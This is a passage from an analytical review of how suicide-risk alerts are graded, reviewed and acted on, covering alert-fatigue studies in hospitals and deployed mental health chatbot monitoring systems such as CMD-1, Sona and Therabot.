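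The psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so adding more raters would not simply average out the disagreement. In interviews, each explained a coherent clinical approach. One put safety first, another wanted above all to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. The first psychiatrist might approve of a reply that immediately gives a crisis line, while the second might see it as a way of ending the conversation.

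The VERA-MH clinicians agreed much more closely, scoring 0.77 on a similar scale. They had detailed criteria, practised together beforehand, and received feedback as they went. All six worked for the same company, so some of the agreement may reflect shared habits. Even so, their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the rating scale.

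In the Sword Health test, the psychologists agreed fairly well on whether a conversation was dangerous (0.79) and less well on which turns were dangerous (0.60). In 73 of the 499 dangerous conversations, with and without the system combined, only one psychologist saw any danger.

This disagreement makes the late alerts harder to interpret. Suppose three psychologists put the start of danger at turns 6, 8 and 8. The study would use turn 6, because one rater was enough. An alert at turn 8 would count as two turns late, even though two of the three psychologists chose that turn. Some of the 55 late alerts may be of this kind. In the conversations that the system caught, its alert came at the same turn as the earliest psychologist's rating 60% of the time, and the psychologists matched one another at about the same rate.

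Researchers could separate the two explanations by publishing each rater's starting turn and measuring the delay from both the earliest and the median. An alert that comes after all the psychologists have seen the danger is late whichever rater's turn is used.

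## Experiments on alert fatigue and human reviewers

An alert helps a user only if a person acts on it. Researchers have studied how people respond to alerts mostly in hospitals and clinics, where record software warns clinicians about drugs, tests or a patient's risk. Hospital clinicians usually get these warnings in the middle of another task, often with the patient in the room, so interruption is a bigger problem for them than for reviewers at a chatbot company. Reading alerts is the reviewers' main task, so monotony affects them more, and they may have only a transcript and a phone number to work with. Some of the hospital findings therefore apply to chatbot review better than others.

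### A pop-up against an icon

The experiment closest to a graded suicide alert took place in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States, which did not screen every patient for suicide risk. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) compared two displays that told clinicians a patient might be at risk. When a patient checked in, a statistical model used diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details to estimate the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. Over six months, this probability reached the 2% threshold in 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), made by 561 patients. The software randomly assigned each of these 596 visits to one of the two displays.

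In one group, a window popped up and an icon appeared in the patient's summary panel. In the other, only the icon appeared, and the clinician had to hover over it to open the same window. Both groups could get the same information, and only the interruption differed.

| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
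| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Walsh and colleagues describe the rate of decisions to screen as 18 times higher with the pop-up, but that figure is an odds ratio. The rate was about 11 times higher, which is still a very large effect. Even so, 58% of visits with the pop-up ended without a decision to screen, and about half of the decisions to screen had no assessment recorded in the notes.

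The icon may have been no better than having no alert. Clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits a year earlier, when there was no alert. That comparison isn't randomized, so it doesn't show that the icon reduced screening. But the software randomized visits, not clinicians, so the same clinician could see both displays, and some may have come to take the absence of a pop-up as reassurance.

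The result suggests that the middle alert level in a chatbot service, "review by a supervisor", could work much like "record only" if it means just a coloured mark on a dashboard that the supervisor might not open. A named reviewer and a deadline would probably help, though the trial tested neither.

The trial does not show how long the pop-up's advantage would last. Its 71 clinicians received about four pop-ups each in six months, hardly enough to cause fatigue, and Walsh and colleagues did not measure whether responses declined. A reviewer for the invented chatbot service described earlier, with 194 alerts a day, would see more in one morning than most of these clinicians saw in the whole trial.

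The trial also does not show that the extra assessments helped patients. The researchers found no record of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or psychiatric admissions in either group within 30 days. The model's average estimate was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among 561 patients. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics. If so, ignoring the pop-up did no harm in many cases. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a larger trial of a suicide-risk model in three health systems.

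### Graded warnings about drug combinations

Doctors who order two drugs that interact badly often get a warning on screen. These warnings are so common that they provide most of the evidence on grading alerts. The best-known comparison, *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), examined 71,350 alerts from two US academic hospitals over a year. Both hospitals used the same service to check orders, but only one displayed the alerts differently according to severity.

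| | Graded alerts | Ungraded alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Accepted, all levels | 29% | 10% |
| Accepted, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Accepted, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The comparison does not show how closely doctors read the alerts, because the 100% came from hard stops. At the hospital with graded alerts, the most severe ones prevented doctors from ordering the two drugs together at all. A presentation slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, labels the two figures "hard stop" and "not a hard stop".

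The moderately severe alerts are better evidence, because doctors could override them. Acceptance was almost three times as high where alerts were graded. The slide attributes this to less fatigue, since fewer alerts interrupted the doctors. This explanation is plausible, but the hospitals also differed in their doctors, patients and ordering software, and the grading was not assigned at random.

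A later change of software at one hospital helps to separate these explanations. In 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own outpatient record system with a commercial one. The old system blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, interrupted doctors for medium ones and displayed the mildest as a line of text. The new system interrupted doctors at all three levels, let them override any alert, and distinguished the levels only by colour, icon and label. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the six months before and after the change. Interruptions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100%, which the old system's block had guaranteed, to 8.4%, and acceptance of medium alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%.

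The new system also covered many more drug pairs, some of them trivial, so doctors might have been rejecting worse advice. Wright and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that set off alerts in both systems. For the most common medium-level pair, acceptance fell from 29.6% in the old system to 8.9% in the new one.

Nine months later, the hospital stopped showing the mildest alerts unless a doctor asked for them. This halved the interruptions about drug interactions, but acceptance rose only from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for medium ones. That suggests the number of alerts wasn't the main problem, although doctors may have already lost trust in the alerts, and there were still almost three times as many as in the old system. Wright and colleagues think workflow probably mattered more. The old system warned doctors as soon as they picked a drug, while the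 new one waited until they signed the order, then showed the warnings in a batch they could dismiss with one click.

This applies fairly well to chatbots. A red label does little if reviewers can treat red alerts like yellow ones. An alert level probably affects reviewers mainly by changing what they have to do, such as requiring them to record a reason before closing the case. A hard stop is harder to copy, because software can block a prescription but cannot make a clinician's phone call succeed. The nearest equivalent is to keep a paused conversation closed until a clinician has assessed the user, but then the user also suffers if the response is slow.

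Many overrides are justified. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a study at a large teaching hospital, counted 38,409 alerts of the highest severity, and doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2%, and one pair of drug types accounted for half of all the alerts, so the main fault was probably in the alerts rather than the doctors.

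Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted more critical events to trigger more interruptive alerts, and would tolerate false alarms for something as dangerous as sepsis. Experimental support for graded alerts is still limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes them as feasible in single-site studies.

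### Repeated reminders

Alert fatigue could arise in at least two ways. Clinicians may get more information than they can sort, or they may respond less to an alert the more often they see it. The first problem requires fewer useless alerts, while changing the alert's appearance might be enough to fix the second.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records held about 1.3 million reminders (for example, about vaccines or diabetes tests) and 326,000 drug alerts. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of the reminders were repeats of one the clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

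Clinicians accepted a 30% smaller share of reminders for each additional reminder they received per visit. If one clinician accepted 20%, a similar clinician who received one more reminder per visit would accept about 14%. The acceptance rate was a further 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference.

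Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians grew used to alerts. Of six new reminders they followed from launch, only one showed an early peak and then a decline. It was a flu vaccine reminder, and many patients seen late in the season had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and they cite an earlier randomized trial in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

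The study is observational, so it does not prove that removing one reminder would raise acceptance by about 30%. Clinicians with many reminders may have had sicker patients and better reasons to refuse, and the study did not check which refusals were mistakes. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which does not fit well with overload as the explanation.

The finding on repeated alerts still matters most for chatbots, because a monitor will keep flagging a user with long-standing suicidal thoughts. Clinicians in the study overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. A supervisor who closed last week's alert as "known, no change" may close this week's the same way, even if the user has since made a suicide plan. Muting repeats altogether would be dangerous because it could hide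 such a change. It would be safer to group a user's alerts into one case, show the reviewer what is new since the last review, and treat any rise in alert level as a new alert.

Constant monitoring produces similar complaints. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track signs such as pulse and breathing, covers 48 studies of alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Staff in some hospitals deliberately switched alarms off. A chatbot company's reviewers are more like nurses who receive a stream of device alarms than like prescribing doctors, although a pulse alarm takes much less interpretation than a transcript.

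### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult software uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the patient's record as the officer fills it in. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and the authors include employees of OpenAI and Penda.

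Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up. The clinician must read and acknowledge it but can then carry on without changing anything.

The levels depend on written instructions and examples given to the model, not on a numerical score. Penda adjusted them after watching clinicians use the software. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, always triggered red, because no diagnosis is safe without them. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red at first. The advice was reasonable, but following it would have required too big a change in how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed the rule.

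Other problems were unrelated to the thresholds. Acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of the half-written note, which produced a cycle of pop-ups. Clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green tick. At first, the software ran its checks only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the checks to the moment the clinician finished each part of the record.

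Penda randomly gave the software to about half of the clinicians. For the others, it ran silently in the background, so Penda knew which alerts they would have received. Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category was still red. At the start, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so the compulsory pop-up had almost no effect on whether clinicians fixed the problem.

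The figure later fell to 20% among clinicians with the software and stayed at about 40% among the others. But by then Penda had made the software faster and more reliable, coached clinicians who ignored alerts, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions, and shown each clinician how they ranked against their peers. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the improvement. The average also doesn't show that the least responsive tenth of clinicians got worse towards the end, despite the coaching.

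Ranking people on a number also gives them a reason to improve that number. A clinician can clear a red alert by changing the patient's treatment or just the wording of the note. Reviewers at a chatbot company could reduce their count of open alerts by closing cases quickly, so a service that ranks them should reread a sample of closed cases.

Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the software rated a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, though their visits took about three minutes longer. The ratings also show how well the software's colours matched the actual quality of care.

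| Final level | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Errors in treatment were more common at more serious alert levels, but physicians still found them in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick for treatment. These physicians agreed only modestly about what counted as a treatment error. For the choice of tests, error rates were about 30% at every level, so the colours did not show which visits were more likely to have an error. A chatbot service could check its own alerts in the same way by having clinicians rate conversations from each level without seeing the level.

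A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the software. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the authors hold Penda stock options. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the software group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the software's favour, but the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so a modest benefit is possible but not established.

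This time, nobody added incentives to follow the advice. Family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified in 72% of cases, whereas pharmacists at the teaching hospital had objected to very few overrides. A low acceptance rate can therefore mean either that the alerts are poor or that clinicians are neglecting good ones, and telling which requires reviewing the cases.

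Neither Penda study compared graded with ungraded alerts, so neither shows that grading alerts by colour helped. Red alerts were also far more common than crises are in chatbot conversations. Early in the first study, about 45% of visits triggered a red alert.

### Watching for rare events

The idea that people are poor at watching for rare events comes from experimental psychology. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint signals. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and to respond when it occasionally made a double step. The double steps were easy to see, but people missed more of them after the first half-hour of a two-hour session.

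Mackworth's experiment tested the effect of time spent on a dull task, but people also miss more targets simply because the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who almost never find a target tend to stop looking sooner.

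A reviewer of chatbot transcripts has a similar job in that nearly everything they read is harmless. But the size of the effect could be quite different in transcripts, because reading is slower than glancing at a picture and a clinician can reread a sentence. An explicit suicide plan is also easier to notice than a tool in a cluttered bag, although something the chatbot failed to say is harder to notice.

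Airports deal with the problem partly by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray stream. A chatbot company could mix invented dangerous transcripts into its reviewers' queue, as long as nobody tried to contact the invented users. Dangerous transcripts would then be less rare in the queue, and the company could measure how many of the invented ones each reviewer misses.

### Checking what an AI has written

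Reviewers can miss errors even when errors are fairly common, because they trust the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients, some with planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

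The physicians were supposed to check and correct every draft, but most errors still got through. The study was a small simulation, and doctors may be more careful when a real patient could be harmed. It also had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, who would have made some mistakes too. The result applies most directly to chatbots whose replies a clinician approves before the user sees them. It applies less directly to a supervisor who reads a flagged conversation afterwards, because the flag gives the supervisor a reason to be suspicious. A bigger risk there may be that a supervisor who sees a low score reads carelessly.

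### Reading everything or reading a selection

Scult and colleagues use the vigilance argument to defend selective review at Grow Therapy. Experiments show that people miss more targets when targets are rare. The argument also depends on the assumptions that clinicians reading transcripts are affected to the same degree and that what reviewers gain in attention outweighs what the monitor fails to select.

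The image-search figures allow a comparison between reading every conversation and reading only flagged ones. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 conversations a day are dangerous, a prevalence of 1%. If reviewers read them all and missed 30% of the dangerous ones, they would find 70 people in danger. A monitor with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 194 conversations, 95 of them dangerous. With a prevalence of about half, reviewers who read only the flagged conversations might miss just 7% of the dangerous ones, and would then find 88 people. That is 18 more people, found in about 19 hours of reading instead of 1,000.

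If reviewers find 93% of the danger in flagged conversations but 70% when they read everything, selective review finds at least as much danger only if the monitor's sensitivity is at least 70/93, or about 75%. In the tests described earlier, monitors exceeded that for users' explicit disclosures. ASTRA's sensitivity to the chatbot's own poor responses to self-harm was 74%, so selective review would save time there but offer no safety advantage.

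The result depends just as much on the reviewers. If clinicians missed only 10% of dangerous transcripts when danger was rare, reading everything would find 90 people and would be slightly safer than selection, even with the better monitor. None of the experiments above measured that miss rate. A direct test would give two groups of clinicians the same transcripts, some of them known to be dangerous. One group would read everything, and the other would read only what a monitor had flagged. The first group would need enough staff to read at a normal pace, so that misses caused by haste weren't mistaken for lapses in vigilance.

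Rarity also weakens the usual check on selective review, which is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Dangerous conversations are rarest in that sample, so reviewers are least alert when reading it. If they missed 30% of the dangerous conversations they read, then for a sample of 600 in which they found none, the upper bound on people missed per day would rise from the 49 calculated earlier to about 70.

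## Deployed systems in which clinicians respond to alerts

A reviewer who decides that an alert is correct still has to reach the user. Several companies and research groups have reported what happened between their alerts and any human contact. Company employees wrote or co-wrote most of these studies.

### CMD-1, a monitor for messages to human clinicians

The best-documented early system monitored patients' messages to human staff rather than to a chatbot. Patients of the telehealth company Cerebral could message their care team about appointments or medication, and some used the same channel in a crisis. According to the company's own analysis, staff took more than nine hours on average to respond. Swaminathan and colleagues built CMD-1 to pick out urgent messages for a team of crisis specialists. It screened for suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence and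 self-injury. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" also counted as crises.

Every ten minutes, a program collected the new messages, reduced their words to their basic form so that "ran" and "runs" both matched "run", and checked them against the company's word list. A logistic regression model then scored only the messages with a match. It added up the weights it had given to the informative words and phrases in each message and converted the total into a probability. If the probability exceeded the threshold, the program posted the message to a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, with a link to the patient's record. A crisis specialist read the message and clicked a button to record whether the alert was right.

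In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, of which 0.55% indicated a crisis. CMD-1's positive predictive value was 0.66. The published rates imply about 780 alerts that month, or 25 a day, of which about 516 correctly identified a crisis.

The specificity of 0.97 applies only to the 9,795 messages that passed the word filter. Over all messages it was about 0.997, because the filter had already set aside more than 90,000 harmless ones. One table in the paper lists 28 crises that the filter wrongly stopped, but the analysis of missed crises lists four, with phrases such as "tired of being alive" that were not on the filter's list. The whole system caught about 93% of the known crises if 28 is correct, or about 97% if four is correct. There may have been other misses, because nobody read a random sample of the unflagged messages, and the team learned of a miss only if another member of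 staff noticed the crisis and reported it, as company policy required.

The threshold is also uncertain. The team looked for the threshold that minimised the weighted total of errors and reports using 1%, although its own weighting implied 4.8%. Poor calibration could explain the difference. On labelled test messages, the model's scores were too extreme, so low scores were too low and the best threshold by this measure would be below 4.8%.

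But a threshold of 1% doesn't fit the live results. Harmless messages had a median score of 1.9% that month, so the model should have flagged more than half of those it scored, but it flagged about 3%. On the earlier test messages, the same threshold had given a specificity of only 0.12. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the live messages being easier to classify, since some of the harmless test messages came from the week before a patient's crisis. By their counts, though, about 70% of the harmless messages they labelled came from a random sample that had passed the same filter. Either the live system used a higher threshold than the paper reports or some of the published figures are wrong. Akshay Swaminathan, the first author, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the clinical team, not the model's developers, should choose the threshold, but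 clinicians can do that only if they know which one is in use.

On a typical day in October, specialists finished triaging half of the alerts within 8 to 13 minutes of the patient sending the message. They usually needed a minute or less once the alert appeared on Slack. Nearly all of the wait came from the software, so running it more often would probably shorten the wait.

The comparison with nine hours is rough. The old figure is an average for chat messages in general, so a few very slow replies can raise it, whereas the new figure is a median for messages that CMD-1 flagged. Triage only meant that a specialist had read the message and clicked a button. Swaminathan and colleagues do not report how soon anyone contacted the patient, or how often they succeeded.

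CMD-1 had a single alert level. *Just in time crisis response*, by Bantilan, Malgaroli and colleagues, describes a system for patients' messages to therapists that came closer to having graded alerts. Expert raters sorted patients into five groups: no risk, risk factors, suicidal ideation, a method, and a plan.

### How a Sona alert leads to a phone call

The Sona study, published in October 2026, follows alerts through to the user. Sona belongs to Pelago, a US company that began with online treatment for substance use. The study's first author, Glasner, is Pelago's Chief Scientific Officer. Glasner and colleagues recruited two groups of adults through websites that supply research participants. The first group, in April 2026, had 624 people who completed the screening, and the second, in July, had 650, all with at least mild symptoms. People who seek out a mental health app themselves may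 differ from both groups.

Every user answered the PHQ-9 in the app, and any answer above "not at all" on item 9 set off an alert. The user immediately saw crisis resources and a notice that a team member would be in touch. At the same time, the alert appeared in the clinicians' shared Slack channel. The first clinician to respond posted an "eyes" emoji to show colleagues that someone had taken the case, and then phoned the user.

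The clinician asked the ASQ questions by phone. If the screen was positive, the clinician followed up with a brief safety assessment and, where appropriate, a safety plan, a written list of steps the person can take when suicidal thoughts return. If nobody answered, the clinician emailed crisis resources and called up to three more times over the next three days. In July, clinicians could also send text messages.

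In the July group, alerts also came from an AI classifier built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which read the whole transcript after each conversation ended. It raised an alert if it found suicidal ideation, current or imminent self-harm, or imminent harm to others. The classifier also received stored memories and summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but these could not trigger an alert without evidence in the current conversation. This rule prevents an old disclosure from causing a new alert every day, but it also means the classifier would miss a slow decline over several weeks if no single conversation contained a clear sign.

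Glasner writes in *Building safety into mental health AI*, a post on Pelago's website, that Sona screens every conversation in real time. That description matches the chatbot's own instructions to ask safety questions, but not the classifier that alerts the clinicians.

### What happened after 365 alerts

In April, 81 of the 624 people (13%) triggered an alert. In July, 172 of 650 (26.5%) did, some of them repeatedly. The totals for both groups in the next table are calculated from the study's figures.

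| | April | July | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 81 | 284 | 365 |
| Alerts that led to contact | 25 | 98 | 123 |
| ASQ assessments completed | 22 | 71 | 93 |
| Negative screens | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Non-acute positive screens | 7 | 40 | 47 |
| Acute positive screens | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Clinicians first attempted contact after an average of 11.2 minutes in April (median about five) and 11.5 minutes in July (median about seven). The researchers could calculate the time for only 91 of the 284 July alerts, even though the system required clinicians to document every attempt. If the missing times were longer than the recorded ones, the true July average is higher than 11.5 minutes.

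Two thirds of the alerts led to no contact. The share of people reached rose from 31% in April to 42% in July, after the clinicians started sending texts. Texting probably helped, since it accounted for 28 of the 98 contacts, but other things changed too. In July, the clinicians had three chances to reach someone who triggered three alerts. Email replies also counted as contact in July but not in April. Counted per alert, contact rose only from 31% to 35%.

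Many of the people whom clinicians could not reach kept using the chatbot. In April, 48 of the 56 unreached people talked with Sona again, having 444 more conversations in total. In July, 55 of 99 did, having 546. The chatbot could therefore still communicate with many people who did not answer a clinician's call, although their continued use does not show that they were safe. Glasner and colleagues suggest that future studies try follow-up questions within the chat, and these figures support doing so.

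About half of the completed assessments were negative. Some of the alerts that led to them were probably false alarms, as expected with such a broad question. In other cases, people may have disclosed something on the questionnaire that they did not want to repeat to a stranger on the phone. Glasner and colleagues report the ASQ results for the two kinds of alert together, so readers cannot tell whether the classifier's alerts were right more often than the questionnaire's.

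### The one acute case

One person answered yes to the question about having thoughts of killing themselves right now. Their response to item 9 had already triggered an alert at the start of the study, but they had not responded to calls, emails or texts. A month later, the follow-up questionnaire triggered another alert. The person did not answer the phone but replied to text messages and disclosed current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan.

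The person then declined the safety assessment and the safety plan. The clinician sent crisis resources, tried but failed to reach the emergency contact, and asked the county's mental health crisis service for a welfare check. The service worked with local police, who visited the person. The person denied any intent to die, received information about local services and did not go to hospital.

The system worked on the second attempt, but the first would also have looked like a success in a study that measured only the time to first outreach. The clinicians found the person through a routine follow-up questionnaire rather than through persistence, since their calls had stopped after a few days. Of the 133 people in the July group with a positive item 9 at the start, 50 did not complete that questionnaire.

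Across both groups, one of the 75 people who completed the ASQ was acutely suicidal (1.3%, 95% confidence interval 0.03% to 7.2%). If the rate was the same among the 155 people whom clinicians never reached, about two of them would have been acutely suicidal, or as many as 11 at the upper limit. Their rate could be quite different, because some may have been avoiding the call.

### Weekends

In July, Sona had clinicians on duty 24 hours a day, five days a week. The company could keep most questionnaire alerts within those hours by choosing when to administer the PHQ-9, and only 1.3% of them came at the weekend. The timing of alerts from conversations depended on when people talked about suicide, and 16% of those alerts (8 of 50) came at the weekend.

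The study does not report how long the 11 weekend alerts waited. None of the 91 recorded waits was longer than 58 minutes, so either someone responded outside working hours or the weekend alerts are missing from the average. If nobody was watching the channel, an alert early on Saturday could have waited two days. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a service has to plan its staffing around when users talk, and that a weekday rota would not cover about one in six conversational alerts.

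### Who should get a call

Many of the Sona alerts came from item 9, where passive thoughts on "several days" in two weeks were enough to trigger one. Most of the people clinicians reached were already receiving care, both in April (18 of 25) and in July. Glasner and colleagues think that contacting these people's existing providers, if it is safe, may often be better than sending emergency services.

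*Suicide risk and REDCap* (Brenner, Sullan and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials that used a higher trigger and did not involve chatbots. One surveyed US sailors every week, and the other surveyed veterans. A clinician considered a call if someone answered 2 or 3 on item 9, or gave certain answers on another suicide scale. Clinicians made contact in 69% of outreaches to sailors and 71% of outreaches to veterans, about twice Sona's rate per alert. The way the trials were set up probably explains more of this difference than the trigger does. Participants had joined trials that included suicide monitoring, and licensed clinicians had their contact details and location ready.

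A higher trigger did not limit the calls to people in acute danger. In the 89 calls that reached veterans, clinicians found low acute risk in 83, intermediate risk in five and high risk in one. The veterans' trial also saved work by having clinicians read the survey answers and, where needed, the medical record before deciding whether to call. They did not call after 75 of the 200 alerts. If clinicians found low acute risk on a first call, they used that person's scores as a baseline and considered another call when the scores rose. This is a practical way to handle repeated alerts about long-standing suicidal thoughts, although a person's risk can also rise without a change in score.

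Glasner and colleagues propose reserving direct contact for higher-risk disclosures. New users would answer the ASQ in the app, and clinicians would immediately contact anyone with an acute positive screen. People with non-acute positive screens would receive safety planning resources, and the company would involve their existing provider if they had one. If everyone had given the same answers in the app as they gave to a clinician, only one of the 93 completed assessments would have required an immediate call.

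The proposal could also make people more honest. Sona told users beforehand that a clinician might contact them, so some may have hidden their suicidal thoughts to avoid a call. The acute case partly supports a written approach, since that person disclosed a plan by text after ignoring the phone. But nobody has tested the ASQ as a form that people fill in alone inside a chatbot, and someone who wrongly answers no to the fifth question would no longer get the call they get today. Clinicians also made safety plans with some of the people in the 47 non-acute screens, and sending a template may not work as well.

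Researchers have tried graded contact of this kind in phone surveys. In *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment*, a study of sexual and gender minority youth, participants rated their current urge to kill themselves from 0 to 10. Those who gave ratings up to 5 received only the standard list of crisis resources. For ratings from 6 to 8, the app also encouraged them to seek help from a therapist, friend or relative. A rating of 9 or 10 alerted staff, who were to phone within 12 hours. This scheme keeps calls rare, but a young person who reports an urge of 8 gets no call, which many clinicians would find hard to accept.

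### The classifier's test and the interviews

Glasner and colleagues also tested the unchanged classifier on a multi-turn version of the CRADLE benchmark. It flagged all 58 dialogues with ongoing active suicidal ideation and wrongly flagged two of 309 harmless ones. Its sensitivity was 100% (95% interval 93.8% to 100%) and its specificity was 99.4% (97.7% to 99.8%).

These are excellent results on the clearest cases. The harmless group contained no dialogues with ambiguous warning signs, and the dangerous group contained no passive ideation. The indirect remarks that cause most of the difficulty fall between the two groups.

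Clinicians also looked for missed disclosures in real conversations and found none, but they read only the conversations of people who had endorsed item 9 or triggered an alert. They would not have read the conversation of a user who denied suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire and later hinted at them to the chatbot without triggering an alert. Glasner and colleagues therefore say they could not measure the share of disclosures the classifier missed.

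Seven people from the July group each received $50 for being interviewed about the alerts. Several were glad that a person had called, including some who felt they had not needed the call. One said it felt good to know people were concerned. Another was pleased by the call even though they had only been talking about past experiences, not a current crisis.

Several interviewees were also surprised by the call, even though some remembered reading that a clinician might call. One had expected an automated message at most. Another felt uneasy about giving emergency contact numbers to an unexpected caller. They suggested telling users about the call on a separate page at sign-up, outside the terms of service, and estimating how soon it would come. These changes would cost little and might raise the contact rate, since people are more likely to answer a call they expect. All interviewees had been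 in contact with a clinician, so the interviews cannot explain why most alerts went unanswered.

### Reading the transcript before calling

Sona's protocol had clinicians phone immediately after an alert, whereas clinicians at Spring Health, a US mental health company, read the conversation first. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), who work for Spring Health, report a two-week pilot in which the company paid 125 adults to use an early version of its chatbot for about an hour a week.

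A classifier checked the conversations in real time for possible harm to the user, whether self-inflicted or from someone else. The developers had made it very sensitive. Ten people (8%) triggered an alert, five of them for possible self-harm. Clinicians read each flagged transcript within two hours and decided that none required a phone call. The five people flagged for possible self-harm had mentioned death in connection with panic attacks or loved ones, or had described risk factors such as feeling like a burden, but none had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

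Reading the conversation before calling spared ten people a needless call and took clinicians little time. This works less well for questionnaire alerts, where there may be no conversation to read. A two-hour wait would also be too long for someone who plans to harm themselves that night, so a service would need a separate, faster route for explicit statements of intent.

The pilot provides little evidence about real crises. It excluded anyone who had reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, had a serious mental illness or was currently in psychotherapy. None of the 125 people needed a call, but by the rule of three, that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.4%, even in this low-risk group. The number of alerts is more useful for planning. If 100,000 people used the chatbot as heavily as the participants did, the pilot's alert rate would produce about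 570 alerts a day. At six minutes each, reading them would take 57 hours a day.

### Therabot and other chatbots in trials

The Therabot trial went further than either of these. Therabot's lead developer, Nicholas Jacobson, told the journalist Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that the team monitored every message to and from the chatbot in near real time, whether or not an algorithm had flagged it. He said they did this because it was the first trial of a generative chatbot designed for mental health treatment.

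Risk classifiers ran at the same time. They distinguished a clear intention to die soon from thoughts of death with no intent, and also covered self-harm, aggression, substance use and eating disorders. When they detected high risk, a red button flashed in the app, offering direct links to 911, the 988 line and a crisis text service. The software also paged the research team, and a staff member called or texted the user.

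Therabot continued the conversation throughout. Jacobson argued that ending it could take away the only help a person in crisis is willing to use. This argument is strongest for users who do not answer the phone, who made up most of those with alerts in the Sona study. But it depends on the chatbot responding well in a crisis, because continuing the conversation could make things worse if the chatbot's replies are part of the danger.

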